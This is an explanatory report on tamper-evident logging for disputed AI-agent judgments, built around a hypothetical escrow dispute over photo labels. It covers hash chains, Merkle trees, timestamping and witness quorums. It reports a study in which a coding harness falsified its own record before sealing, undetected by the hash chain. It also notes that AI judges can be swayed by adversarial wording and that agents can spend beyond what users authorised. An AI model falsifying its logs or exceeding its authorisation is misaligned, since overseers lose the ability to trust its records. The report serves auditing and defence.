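# Tamper-evident records of disputed judgments made by or about AI agents

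## What a record of a disputed judgment has to prove

A tamper-evident record lets readers detect later changes but does not prevent them. This report covers such records of disputed judgments made by or about AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as buying or sending something, on someone else's behalf. A judgment is a decision about a person's claim, conduct or content, and a party may contest it. The record of a judgment is whatever people keep about it: the inputs, the rules, the output and its reasons, and who wrote each and when.

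These disputes come up in three settings. In commerce, software decides whether goods or work match what the buyer ordered, and so who gets the money. In content moderation, a platform's software removes a post or suspends an account, and the user asks why and appeals. In adjudication, arbitrators, courts and public agencies use models to sort evidence or draft rulings, and the losing party may want to know how much of the ruling a person decided.

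In each setting, the people who review the decision were usually not there when it was made. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists auditability among its principles for autonomous agents, meaning that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both while it runs and afterwards. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that nobody can yet do this with confidence for most deployed systems. Logs often omit retries and approvals, and they rarely have any protection against undetected edits.

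### The photo-labelling case

In a hypothetical case, a buyer wants labels for 1,000 photos of vehicles. The buyer's agent agrees to pay a seller's agent $200 for labels that are at least 95% accurate, and puts the money in escrow, where a third party holds it until someone decides who should get it. After the seller's agent delivers the labels, an AI model acting as judge takes a random sample of 200 photos, compares the seller's labels with its own reading of each photo, and finds 186 correct, or 93%. The judge orders a refund. The seller, who has delivered the work and received no payment, contests the ruling.

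*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes a protocol in which a third-party evaluator agent assesses the work before the escrow releases any money. The buyer and seller need to trust each other less, but both have to trust the evaluator, and a compromised evaluator can keep approving bad work or rejecting good work.

By the time the seller complains, five things exist in writing.

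| Item | Contents | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | 1,000 photos, at least 95% accuracy, $200, an AI judge | The buyer's agent and the seller's agent |
| Delivery | One file of 1,000 labels | The seller's agent |
| Instructions and sample | The judge's prompt, the numbers of the 200 photos, a finding on each | The judge's operator |
| Ruling | 186 of 200 correct, 93%, refund | The judge model, as the operator's software saved it |
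| Payment | $200 in, $200 back to the buyer | The escrow service |

The right-hand column matters because everything that decided the case came from the judge's operator. The seller's side wrote the delivery and half of the terms.

### Harnesses, hashes, signatures and logs

The harness, which is the software that runs an agent and passes on its tool calls, usually writes the agent's log, rather than the agent itself. The log lists entries in the order the harness made them. In the photo case, the harness sent the 200 photos to the model and saved what came back, so the judge's log is the harness's record of what the judge did.

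A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from any data. The same data always give the same hash, and changing even one label out of a thousand changes it. If the escrow service records the hash of the seller's file on arrival, a different file swapped in later will not match it.

A digital signature is used to establish whose data these are. The signer has two matching keys, which are long numbers, and keeps one secret and publishes the other. Only the holder of the secret key can make the signature for a given piece of data, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check ties the data to a key, and to a person only if that person kept the secret key secret.

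Logging systems combine hashes and signatures. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so editing an old entry breaks the link that follows. Merkle trees, which arrange hashes in branches, make very long logs quicker to check. Whoever writes the log can also sign it. People often call adding a hash chain or a signature "sealing" the record.

None of this makes a log tamper-proof, because whoever controls the disk can overwrite it. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two weaker properties. A blockchain is tamper evident because each block has a cryptographic link to the previous one, and it becomes tamper resistant as new blocks make the older ones harder to modify. An ordinary log on one company's server has at most the first property. Nakrani (2026) presents a small logging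 library built on a hash chain in *AuditWeave* and concedes that someone who controls the storage could edit an entry and then recompute the whole chain. Someone else has to hold a copy of the latest hash to detect this.

The auditor is someone who took no part in the events and checks the record on behalf of others. In the photo case, this might be an arbitrator or a marketplace employee who handles complaints. Either way, the auditor has only what somebody wrote down.

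### Four questions for the reviewer

The seller can attack the ruling in several ways, and each puts a different demand on the record.

The seller may claim that the judge read different labels from the ones the seller's agent delivered, or that an operator later changed a few findings from "correct" to "wrong". The reviewer therefore has to find out whether anyone has changed the record. A record has integrity if the entries supplied have not changed since someone sealed them.

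The seller may instead suspect that the ruling came from a cheaper model than the operator promised, or that the operator wrote the reasons only after the complaint arrived. The record then has to prove who wrote it and when. Archivists have thought about this problem for much longer than software engineers have. *Reliability and Authenticity*, a mid-1990s article by the archival scholar Luciana Duranti, names the date and the signature as the two elements that a record most commonly needs. The date establishes the writer's relationship to the events, and the signature makes a particular person responsible for the content.

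A third suspicion is that the record leaves something out. Suppose the judge drew two samples, the first came out at 96%, and the log holds only the second. Every entry in the log is true, so checking the entries for accuracy would not reveal the omission. The reviewer also has to ask whether the log is complete, meaning that it contains everything that should have been recorded.

The record also has to show why the judge ruled as it did. If four of the fourteen labels the judge counted as wrong are pickups that the seller called "truck" and the judge called "car", the outcome depends on a definition. Counting those four as correct would raise the score from 93% to 95% (190 of 200), and the seller would be paid. To check the ruling, a reviewer needs the terms as they stood on the day, the judge's instructions, the identifying numbers of the 200 photos, and the finding on each. An entry that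 reads only "93%, refund" contains none of this.

Designers can easily leave out the fourth question. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes an escrow scheme for agents. The message that locks the fee contains a job number, a hash of the agreement, a reference to the locked money and a signature. The message that settles the job contains the job number, the same hash, the outcome (release or refund) and a settlement reference. It has no field for the evaluator's reasons, so they have to be recorded elsewhere, if anyone records them.

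Nian and colleagues make the point more formally. They consider rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior user approval", and show that if no log entry contains a field the rule depends on, the rule is undecidable from that log, meaning a reviewer cannot tell from it whether the agent complied, however many events it holds. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) recommends that before anyone checks a claim about an agent, they fix the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. In the photo case, the parties would have had to agree in advance on what counts as a truck.

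### Why one good answer does not supply the others

Strong cryptography does not ensure that a record does well on all four questions. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and then made aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified on all 28 because it protects entries only from the moment they are sealed, and the record was already false by then. Only a separate account of the same events, kept by a party outside the harness's control, gives a reviewer something to compare the record with. The seller has the same problem if the judge's harness drops the favourable first sample before sealing the log.

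Signatures and dates have a similar limit. Duranti calls a record authentic when it is what it claims to be, and reliable when a reader can treat it as standing for the fact itself, and insists that authenticity does not ensure reliability. Reliability depends on whether the record's form was complete and how tightly rules governed its making. An e-mail written under no such rules, Duranti says, "does not become reliable when electronically sealed or time stamped." Almost the same argument applies to a model's ruling, though a modern harness at least follows a fixed routine, which a hurried manager may not.

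Gaps also arise without bad intent. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) considers software that sits between an agent and its tools and allows or blocks each call. If that software allows a call and then loses the record of its decision, the action runs and leaves no evidence. If it records a decision but fails to deliver it, the log lists an action that may never have happened. The paper adds that records are hardest to keep complete when a system is under stress, which is probably also when disputes start.

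A reviewer should therefore be careful about concluding that something didn't happen because the record doesn't show it. In an example that Zhao constructed for teaching, a company requires a person to approve certain e-mails before its agent sends them. No approval can be found for one e-mail, but the company has lost that hour's approval log in a storage migration. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and reporting a violation would be a mistake, since the approval may have been given. The lost log counts as a separate fault in record-keeping. The rule is fair to the company, but it also benefits companies that lose logs often, and Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when evidence is missing from a record.

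Payment records are a common example of reliable records that may not settle a dispute. They are usually signed, dated and hard to alter, yet a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported from a banking conference. Google's Agent Payments Protocol also records the information each participant received, but according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), that doesn't help when the agent buys something its user did not approve. The agent payment systems from Visa and Mastercard attest to who the agent is and what the user authorized. *RAILS* (2026) points out that none of them determines whether the agent's action met the obligation, which is the whole dispute in the photo case.

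### A perfect record of a wrong ruling

The ruling can be wrong even if nobody changed the record, the right parties signed it at the right times, and it is complete, with reasons for all 200 findings.

Suppose exactly 950 of the 1,000 labels are right, so the seller met the terms. A random sample of 200 will contain ten errors on average, but about one time in ten it will contain fourteen or more. Quality engineers call the chance of rejecting a batch that is good enough the producer's risk, and NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives typical values between 0.2 and 0.01, so a rule that rejected the batch at fourteen errors would be unremarkable. But the judge in this case refunds the buyer whenever the sample falls below 95% accuracy, which takes only eleven errors. Under this rule, a seller whose work exactly meets the standard loses about four times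 in ten, and a batch that is really 93% accurate passes about one time in seven.

The fault lies in the terms, because the parties agreed on 95% without saying how large a sample the judge should take or how far a sample may fall short before the buyer gets a refund. Cryptography can't fix that, but if the record includes the sample size and the rule, the reviewer can do the calculation above and see how weak the ruling is.

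The model may also be wrong about the photos. "186 correct" means the judge agreed with the seller 186 times, and both could have misread the same blurred van. According to *RAILS*, models used as judges are known to favour answers for their position or length and to favour their own output, and a party can sway them with adversarial wording. A log can accurately record a biased finding. Nakrani accepts this limit, describing AuditWeave as a layer that "documents a process rather than adjudicating its correctness".

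### Judgments by agents and judgments about agents

The photo ruling is a judgment both by an agent and about one, since the seller's agent did the labelling. These two roles are worth keeping apart because the evidence for them comes from different parties.

A reviewer of an agent's judgment wants to know what went into it: the instructions, the model version and the material the agent saw. The agent's own harness records nearly all of that. When the dispute is about an agent's conduct, the reviewer wants to know what the agent did, and the usual source is that agent's own log. In Zhao's constructed example, the company says that a person approves every external e-mail. For another of the e-mails, which the agent sends with an attachment to a press address, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no permission on file.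 If the server's log is complete, that log, which the agent did not write, shows that this one e-mail contradicts the company's claim. What the person who clicked "confirm" understood remains unknown.

A judgment made by one agent can also become evidence in a judgment about another, as happens if the marketplace lowers the rating of the seller's agent because of the refund. A later buyer who looks up the rating sees a single number, not the refund ruling that lowered it or the fourteen disputed photos behind that ruling.

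## How hashes, signatures and Merkle trees expose changes

In the photo case, the judge's operator logs its rulings, and the refund ruling is entry 5 of eight, counting from 0. The entry holds the terms, the hash of the seller's file, the 200 photo numbers with a finding on each, and the line "186 of 200 correct, refund". Suppose someone with access to the operator's disk later changes 186 to 196. The entry now gives the seller a score of 98%, and the escrow service appears to have paid the wrong party. Whether a reviewer can catch the edit depends on what the operator computed beforehand and on who else holds a copy.

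### Hashing and chaining the ruling

The operator's software first has to turn the entry into bytes, the same way every time. If two programs store the same ruling with the fields in a different order, or if one writes 0.93 and the other 0.930, the hashes will be completely different. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) therefore treats the choice of one fixed encoding as a security step. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a binary format with strict rules for hashing, because JSON, a common text format, leaves room for variation in numbers, field order and accented characters.

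The software then hashes the bytes, most often with SHA-256, which turns input of any length into 256 bits. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) requires a hash function to be easy to compute and collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with the same output, to be infeasible to find. Changing 186 to 196 alters about half of the 256 bits, and the editor can't feasibly find another edit, such as moving a comma, that restores the old hash.

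If the hash sits beside the entry on the same disk, though, the editor just computes a new one. A hash chain makes this harder by putting each hash inside the next link:

```
c5 = H(c4 ‖ entry 5)
c6 = H(c5 ‖ entry 6)
```

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces end to end. Editing entry 5 changes c5, so it no longer matches the copy stored with entry 6. To hide the edit, the editor has to rewrite every link from there to the end of the log.

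Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on a synthetic log of 10,000 agent actions, editing or deleting an entry at each of ten positions. Checking the chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. Another log would be unlikely to give a different result, since this one follows almost directly from how the chain is built.

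Someone can rewrite an entire chain, as Nakrani conceded about AuditWeave. If the operator signs every link, an intruder without the secret key cannot produce valid signatures for the rewritten entries, but the operator can. The operator can also delete entries 5 to 7 and hand over a shorter chain in which every remaining link and signature is valid.

To prevent this, someone outside has to hold a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the log's length and latest hash. Suppose the operator sends the seller a checkpoint after entry 7. If the operator later rewrites the ruling, the recomputed hash will differ from the seller's copy. If the operator cuts off the end, the log will have fewer entries than the checkpoint states. Because the operator signed the checkpoint, the seller can show it to an arbitrator, and the operator will have trouble disowning it. The checkpoint doesn't protect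 later entries. It also fails if the operator shows the buyer and the seller different histories, called a split view, unless they compare checkpoints.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) covers the case where an intruder takes over the machine that keeps the log. The machine starts with a secret value and leaves a copy of it on a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses the current value to compute a check code for each entry, then replaces the value with its hash and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives at entry 500 finds only the value for entry 500 and cannot compute new codes for entries 0 to 499, because the hash can't be reversed. From entry 500 on, the intruder can write anything. The scheme also does not protect against an operator who kept the starting value, which is the seller's worry in the photo case.

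### Establishing the date

The operator's signature on the ruling does not prove when the operator signed it, because the operator also fills in the date. Haber and Stornetta consider a timestamping service that receives a document's hash, adds the time, signs both and sends them back. The service never sees the document and need not store anything. But a dishonest service could sign a false time, so they looked for a way to constrain the service.

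They proposed linking the certificates. If the ruling is the service's 812th request, its certificate contains the hash from request 811, and the certificate for request 813 contains the ruling's hash. The service also tells each client who came next. A reviewer who suspects that the operator and the service colluded can ask client 813 for that certificate, then ask client 814 if still suspicious. To backdate the ruling by a month, the service would have to put the ruling's hash into certificates that other clients already hold.

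Haber and Stornetta saw that a forger could still cheat their timestamping scheme by making a fake chain of certificates long enough to outlast the most suspicious challenger. Mike Just showed in *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* that a single client working with the service could backdate a document, although the scheme was supposed to work without trust in the service. The practical remedy was to publish the chain's current hash. The company Surety has used the design since 1995, and its hash still appeared in the New York Times in 2018, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020). To hide a change, a forger would have to alter the newspaper in every library that keeps it.

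Haber and Stornetta also proposed a version without a central service. The document's hash determines an effectively random set of other clients, who must each sign and date it. Someone who wants a false date has to keep altering the document until its hash selects only clients willing to lie. If half of all clients would lie and the scheme requires 40 signatures, that takes about a trillion attempts on average.

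All these methods show only that a document existed by a certain time. The operator could have written the ruling in March and had it stamped in June. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, point out that a document can be shown to have been finished after a certain time only if it contains something that nobody could have predicted before then. If the ruling includes the hash that the service published on a given morning, the operator can't have finished it the day before.

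The upper limit matters more in most disputes, because the seller suspects that the operator wrote the reasons after the complaint arrived. Haber and Stornetta recommend that companies routinely stamp all their documents, before anyone knows which ones will be embarrassing. An operator who does this has already stamped the ruling by the time the seller contests it, so it is too late to improve it. An operator who stamps only contested rulings loses this benefit.

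### Merkle trees

Checking a chain takes longer as it grows, because the reviewer has to recompute every later link to confirm that the latest checkpoint covers an early ruling. Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype stores 512 bytes per event, so for a log of 1,048,576 entries the reviewer would have to read up to 537 megabytes, nearly all of it about other people's disputes.

A Merkle tree hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the pairs of hashes, and continues until one hash is left, which is the root. Ralph Merkle devised such trees for directories of public keys, and Bayer and colleagues brought them to timestamping in 1992. The best-known current design is a standard for public logs of the certificates that vouch for a website's identity. In it, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the two kinds of hash like this:

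```
leaf hash = H(0x00 ‖ entry)
node hash = H(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)
```

The byte 0x00 marks an entry, and 0x01 marks a pair of hashes. Without these bytes, a dishonest operator could join two neighbouring hashes into one 64-byte string and present it as an entry, because the string's hash would already be in the tree.

The operator's eight entries give this tree, in which h5 is the leaf hash of the photo ruling:

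```
                  root
              /          \
         h0123            h4567
         /   \            /   \
       h01   h23        h45   h67
       / \   / \        / \   / \
      h0 h1 h2 h3      h4 h5 h6 h7
```

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time, then publishes the result, called a signed tree head. It serves the same purpose as the checkpoint on a chain.

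To prove that the photo ruling is in the log, the operator gives the reviewer three hashes, h4, h67 and h0123. The reviewer computes the rest:

```
h5    = H(0x00 ‖ ruling)
h45   = H(0x01 ‖ h4 ‖ h5)
h4567 = H(0x01 ‖ h45 ‖ h67)
root  = H(0x01 ‖ h0123 ‖ h4567)
```

If the last line equals the root in the signed tree head, the ruling is in the log exactly as the reviewer has it. Changing 186 to 196 would change h5 and every hash computed from it. This inclusion proof gives the reviewer no information about the other seven rulings beyond three hashes. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, instead of the 537 megabytes.

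The seller may also want to check that the operator has only added entries since the last visit. Suppose the seller saved the tree head when the log had four entries and its root was h0123. The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends a single hash, h4567, as a consistency proof. The seller hashes the saved root together with h4567 and compares the result with the new root. A match shows that the first four entries are the same and in the same order, because an edit to any of them would have changed h0123, and the operator would then need a hash collision to produce a match. Other sizes can take more hashes. Laurie and colleagues give the example of a log that grows from three entries to seven, which takes four hashes. The maximum for a log of 1,048,576 entries is 21.

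The idea of proving that a later log extends an earlier one comes from the history tree that Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach published in 2009. Laurie and colleagues describe their tree as essentially the same, except in how it handles logs whose size is not a power of two. How a tree handles those sizes can affect whether different batches get different roots. Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype uses the last hash twice when a row has an odd number of hashes, so a batch of three entries gets the same root as a batch of those three entries with the last one repeated. The sequence numbers in their event records would reveal the repeat, but a system without them would need some other record of the batch size.

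In the test with ten positions, adding Merkle trees exposed every edit and deletion, including the ones the chain had missed at the last entry, because the root for each batch of 100 events already covered that entry. Neither structure alone detected a fork, in which the operator continues the log in two different ways from the same starting point. Bindschaedler and colleagues detected it only when they compared the forked version with a root they had published elsewhere. A valid inclusion proof does not show whether the operator has held back other entries.

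### Publishing a fingerprint without the ruling

The operator can hand out roots and hashes freely only if they don't reveal the contents. A hash keeps a document private only if nobody can guess the text. Haber and Stornetta thought that sending a hash in place of the document solved the privacy problem, and it does for a patent application, but a ruling can be guessable. Suppose an outsider knows the wording of the operator's standard line, knows that the buyer got a refund, and sees the line's hash. A refund means that the score was between 0 and 189 out of 200. The outsider can hash all 190 versions of the line on a laptop in a fraction of a second and find the one that matches.

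A commitment fixes this by mixing in a secret random value r before hashing:

```
commitment = H(r ‖ "186 of 200 correct, refund")
```

If r is 128 bits long, an outsider trying to guess the score would have to test every score with each of about 3 × 10^38 possible values of r. The operator keeps r and later opens the commitment by giving the reviewer both r and the text. The operator cannot open it to a different score without finding a collision, meaning a second pair of value and text with the same hash.

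If the operator commits to each of the 200 findings separately, the reviewer can ask for the findings on the fourteen disputed photos without opening the rest. Each finding needs its own secret random value, because a finding can only be "correct" or "wrong", and without that value an outsider could work out each one in at most two guesses.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the full content of each event and put only its hash in the log. They write that a check against the log therefore reveals nothing about the content. As they describe it, though, the log holds a plain hash, which protects a long tool output much better than a yes-or-no approval, because someone who sees the log could hash both possible answers and compare. Each event has its own encryption key, so an operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand by releasing only those three keys. But anyone who obtains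 the key for a whole batch, by court order for example, can read everything in the batch.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a scheme in which the service that an agent calls signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. Owners find their receipts by the hash of the token that authorised the agent. Anyone who guessed the token could find them too, so Sello requires tokens to contain at least 128 unpredictable bits.

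Commitments can also fix a choice before the parties know its consequences. The photo judge's operator could commit to the list of 200 photo numbers before the labels arrive, then open the commitment when it issues the ruling. The seller could not give those photos special care, and the operator could not replace the sample after seeing its score.

### Stolen keys and false dates

A thief who copies the operator's secret key can sign a new ruling with any date on it, and the signature will be valid. The usual response is to revoke the key by announcing that nobody should accept its signatures from a certain time on. The reviewer then has to decide which clock to use to tell whether a signature was made before that time.

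Suppose a thief copies the key on 3 March, and the operator discovers the theft and revokes the key on 20 March. On 25 March the thief signs a ruling and dates it 1 February. A reviewer who goes by the date in the ruling will accept it, because that date is before the revocation. A reviewer who goes by when a public log added the ruling will reject it. Figuera builds this second rule into Sello. A service with a stolen key can backdate its own receipt, but it can't control when the log adds it.

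Figuera presents the rule as new, although much of it is in Bayer and colleagues' 1992 paper. They observed that a signature remains valid after the key is compromised if someone timestamped the document and signature together while only the legitimate signer could have produced the signature.

The rule leaves a gap between the theft and the revocation. If the thief's ruling entered the log on 10 March, it passes. The operator could move the revocation back to 3 March, but that would also invalidate the honest rulings from 3 to 20 March. An operator could also abuse backdating by reporting a theft that never happened, dated just before a ruling it wants to disown. It seems sensible to put the revocation itself in the log and to treat any earlier date in it as a claim that the operator has to support with other evidence. The log's operator could also lie about the time, which is one reason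 to publish the log's roots somewhere else.

### A blockchain or a timestamping service

Publishing a root outside the operator's control is called anchoring. The root can go to a timestamping service, which returns it with a time and a signature, or into a transaction on a public blockchain, where thousands of computers keep a copy. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare the options.

| Where the root goes | What the reviewer relies on | What the parties must agree on beforehand | Cost per event |
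|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own signed hash | The signing key | The signer's key | Negligible |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Which log | Low |
| Timestamping service | The service | Which service | Low |
| Public blockchain | The chain keeps running and does not reverse old blocks | Nothing about where the root goes | Medium |

Their case for the blockchain rests on the third column. Two companies whose agents are in a dispute may never have agreed on a neutral service, but both can use a blockchain. The advantage is a little smaller than it looks, because the reviewer still has to learn from another source which blockchain account belongs to the operator.

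The cost depends on the chain and on how often the operator anchors. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing charge for 100 anchoring transactions on a test network and converted it into dollars at assumed prices. Anchoring 100,000 events with one root per 100 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain (about $6.89 per root) and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it (about a quarter of a cent per root). Fewer roots cost less but leave more time for tampering. At one event per second, a root for every 100 events gives the operator up to 100 seconds to rewrite a new entry, and a root for every 1,000 gives about 17 minutes. They did not build or time the alternatives, so the entries "negligible" and "low" are estimates.

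The blockchain adds little in the photo case. The buyer's and seller's agents had already agreed on an escrow service and a judge, and could have named a timestamping service in the same terms. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves think that a log or a timestamping service may be better where the parties have agreed on an auditor.

Brömme, whose design uses a blockchain, notes that an anchor shows that certain data existed no later than a certain time and have not changed since, but not who wrote them or whether they are true. The order of the anchors also doesn't establish the order of events, because fees and network delays determine whose transaction comes first when several agents anchor at once. If it matters whether the judge ruled before or after the seller sent a correction, the log needs its own sequence numbers.

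### Keeping a record sound for ten years

Suppose the seller can still sue in 2036. By then, the signature algorithm the operator used in 2026 may be weak enough for a forger to produce the operator's signature on any ruling. The signature on the old ruling would still verify, but it would no longer prove that the operator signed it.

Haber and Stornetta note that if someone breaks the function that protects a payment system, past transfers still stand, but if someone breaks the hash function behind a timestamp, every earlier timestamp comes into question. They suggested that the holder have the old certificate stamped again by a newer method before the old one fails. Bayer and colleagues corrected a mistake in this renewal method a year later. The holder has to renew the document and the certificate together. If the new stamp covers only the old certificate, it covers only the old hash of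 the ruling, and a forger who later learns to make collisions may be able to show two different rulings that match that hash.

The operator or the seller has the photo ruling and its signature timestamped in 2026. Before that timestamp's algorithm weakens, one of them gets a second timestamp, made with a stronger algorithm, that covers the ruling, the signature and the first timestamp. In 2036, a reviewer checks the newest timestamp, whose algorithm is still secure, and works backwards. Each timestamp shows that the signature or timestamp it covers existed when only the rightful signer could have made it.

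If only the signature algorithm is failing, the operator can renew a Merkle log by signing its current root with the new algorithm. That one signature covers every entry, including the old signatures stored in them. If the hash function is failing, somebody has to hash every document again, which is possible only if somebody still has the documents.

This stopped being a distant concern on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had independently discovered mathematical flaws in part of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US agency NIST, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies name no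 algorithms and are withholding their methods. They are moving their own systems to the NIST standards by the first half of 2027, a change they had planned to make over several years.

Others have tried to work out which algorithms they mean. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, examined advice that the US National Security Agency gave three days earlier. The agency told operators to look for a list of algorithms in their systems. The list includes P-256 and Ed25519, two of the most widely used signature algorithms, but not RSA or the larger curve P-384. Valsorda concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's older guidance already specified P-384 and long RSA keys, so the list might look the same without any new attack. Neither has inside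 knowledge, and Hurst adds that people can know what to do without settling the question.

Sello signs its receipts with Ed25519, as do at least four of the seven similar schemes that Figuera surveys. If Valsorda is right, their existing receipts will remain trustworthy only if a timestamp or a log with a sound signature covers them before forgers can use the attack. The public discussion concerns signatures and the exchange of encryption keys, not SHA-256, so the trees and chains appear to be safe for now. The signature algorithm may also need to be replaced more than once. In July 2026 Anthropic published an improved attack that recovers secret keys in HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme. One of its researchers had developed the attack with the model Mythos Preview.

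Renewal can preserve proof of signatures and dates, but not secrecy. Sello encrypts its receipts with X25519, which uses the same family of curves as Ed25519, and leaves them in a public log where anyone can copy them. If that encryption is broken, a new timestamp will still prove when a service issued a receipt, but anyone who kept a copy will be able to read it.

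## How outsiders catch a dishonest or faulty log

In the photo case, the seller can check that the refund ruling is in the operator's log, and the marketplace's auditor can check that no earlier entries have been changed or removed. Both checks can succeed even if the operator shows the two people different logs.

Suppose the operator signs two different tree heads, each for eight entries, and sends one to the seller and the other to the auditor, who counts refunds. Entries 0 to 4 are the same in both histories, but entry 5 is the refund ruling in the seller's and a ruling that paid another seller in the auditor's. The hashes in the seller's inclusion proof lead to the root in the seller's tree head, and the auditor's consistency proof from last month's tree head is also valid. To maintain this split view, the operator has to keep answering each reader from that reader's branch, because no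 consistency proof connects a tree head on one branch to a later one on the other.

### Comparing tree heads

The seller and the auditor can expose the split view by comparing their signed tree heads. If the two heads cover the same number of entries but have different roots, the operator's signatures on both are proof that anyone can check, and the operator's only defence is that someone stole the key. If the seller's head covers eight entries and the auditor's covers twelve, they have to ask the operator for a consistency proof between the two. An operator who can't produce one may blame a server fault, at least for a while.

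Engineers call this exchange gossip. It needs readers who know about each other and a channel that the operator doesn't control. It has never worked well on the web. A browser that passed on what it received from the logs would also reveal which sites its user visits, and an attacker who controls the user's connection can block the exchange. Gossip is easier for the parties to a deal, because the seller's agent and the escrow service already send each other messages and could add the latest tree head to each one. The auditor has no existing contact with either, so it would have to be added to the exchange.

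### Witnesses and quorums

A witness compares tree heads before anyone relies on the log. It keeps the last head it signed for that log and signs a new head only after checking that the new one extends the old one. Suppose a witness has signed the operator's head at four entries. The operator submits the seller's eight-entry head with a consistency proof, and the witness signs it. If the operator then submits the auditor's eight-entry head, the witness refuses to sign because the root differs from the one it already signed for that size.

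One honest witness is enough to show that a log only grows, according to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, but it takes several to show that everyone sees the same log. Witnesses do not check the content of the entries, so an honest witness will sign a tree head that covers a fraudulent ruling.

When a log has several witnesses, readers need a rule for how many signatures are enough. Suppose the escrow terms name seven witnesses, and a ruling counts only if at least five have signed the tree head that covers it. A split view then needs five signatures on each of two histories, or ten in all from seven witnesses. An honest witness signs at most one history, so the operator must get at least three witnesses to sign both. The log can keep running with two witnesses offline.

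| Signatures required, out of 7 | Witnesses who must collude in a split view | Witnesses who may be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 |

If a log requires signatures from k of its n witnesses, at least 2k − n witnesses must collude to split it into two conflicting signed histories, and up to n − k can be offline without stopping it. Niels Möller analyzed the problem on the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source logging project, and added that dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign. To withstand both attacks from the same number of dishonest witnesses, k must be more than two thirds of n. For example, if a log requires signatures from five of seven witnesses, two dishonest witnesses can neither split the log nor stop it. Requiring two of three is not enough, because one dishonest witness can sign both histories. A log needs at least four witnesses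 to withstand both attacks from one dishonest witness.

A simple majority is therefore a weak rule. With 15 witnesses and eight signatures required, a dishonest operator needs just one accomplice among the witnesses to get two conflicting histories signed. Readers must also use the same list of witnesses. If the seller trusts one group of seven and the auditor trusts seven others, the operator can show each group its own history without corrupting anyone.

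The arithmetic also assumes that the witnesses are independent, and so far they mostly aren't. Sigsum's first ready-made policy for production use names three witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. Rudberg (2026) acknowledges in *Named policies for Sigsum* that these companies have the same parent. Transparency.dev counts 15 dedicated witness devices with custodians around the world, but one team at Google, TrustFabric, backs the network. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness and a staging witness, both run on a best-effort basis, and a production witness with no launch date. An operator who wanted seven independent witnesses for a log of rulings would probably have to recruit some of them.

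### Website certificates

Public logs have been tested in practice longest for website certificates. A certificate authority signs each website's certificate, and a browser accepts a certificate from any authority on its list, even one the site's owner has never dealt with. In 2011 an intruder broke into one of these authorities, the Dutch company DigiNotar.

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the investigators' final report for the Dutch government, dates the break-in at DigiNotar to 17 June and the first fraudulent certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the fraudulent certificates it knew about, and believed it had contained the intrusion. On 28 August someone publicly posted a fraudulent certificate for google.com that DigiNotar had missed. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google. The investigators identified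 531 fraudulent certificates and 298,140 internet addresses affected by the interception, 95% of them in Iran.

Investigators of the DigiNotar breach could not determine how many more fraudulent certificates there were. DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder had taken over, and the intruder had tampered with them. Suspicious entries therefore supported only inconclusive findings, and a lack of such entries could not rule out unauthorized activity.

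The break-in prompted Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs run by several organisations (Cloudflare, *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1*, 2025). The logs let a site's owner find a bad certificate, but they don't prevent one from being issued.

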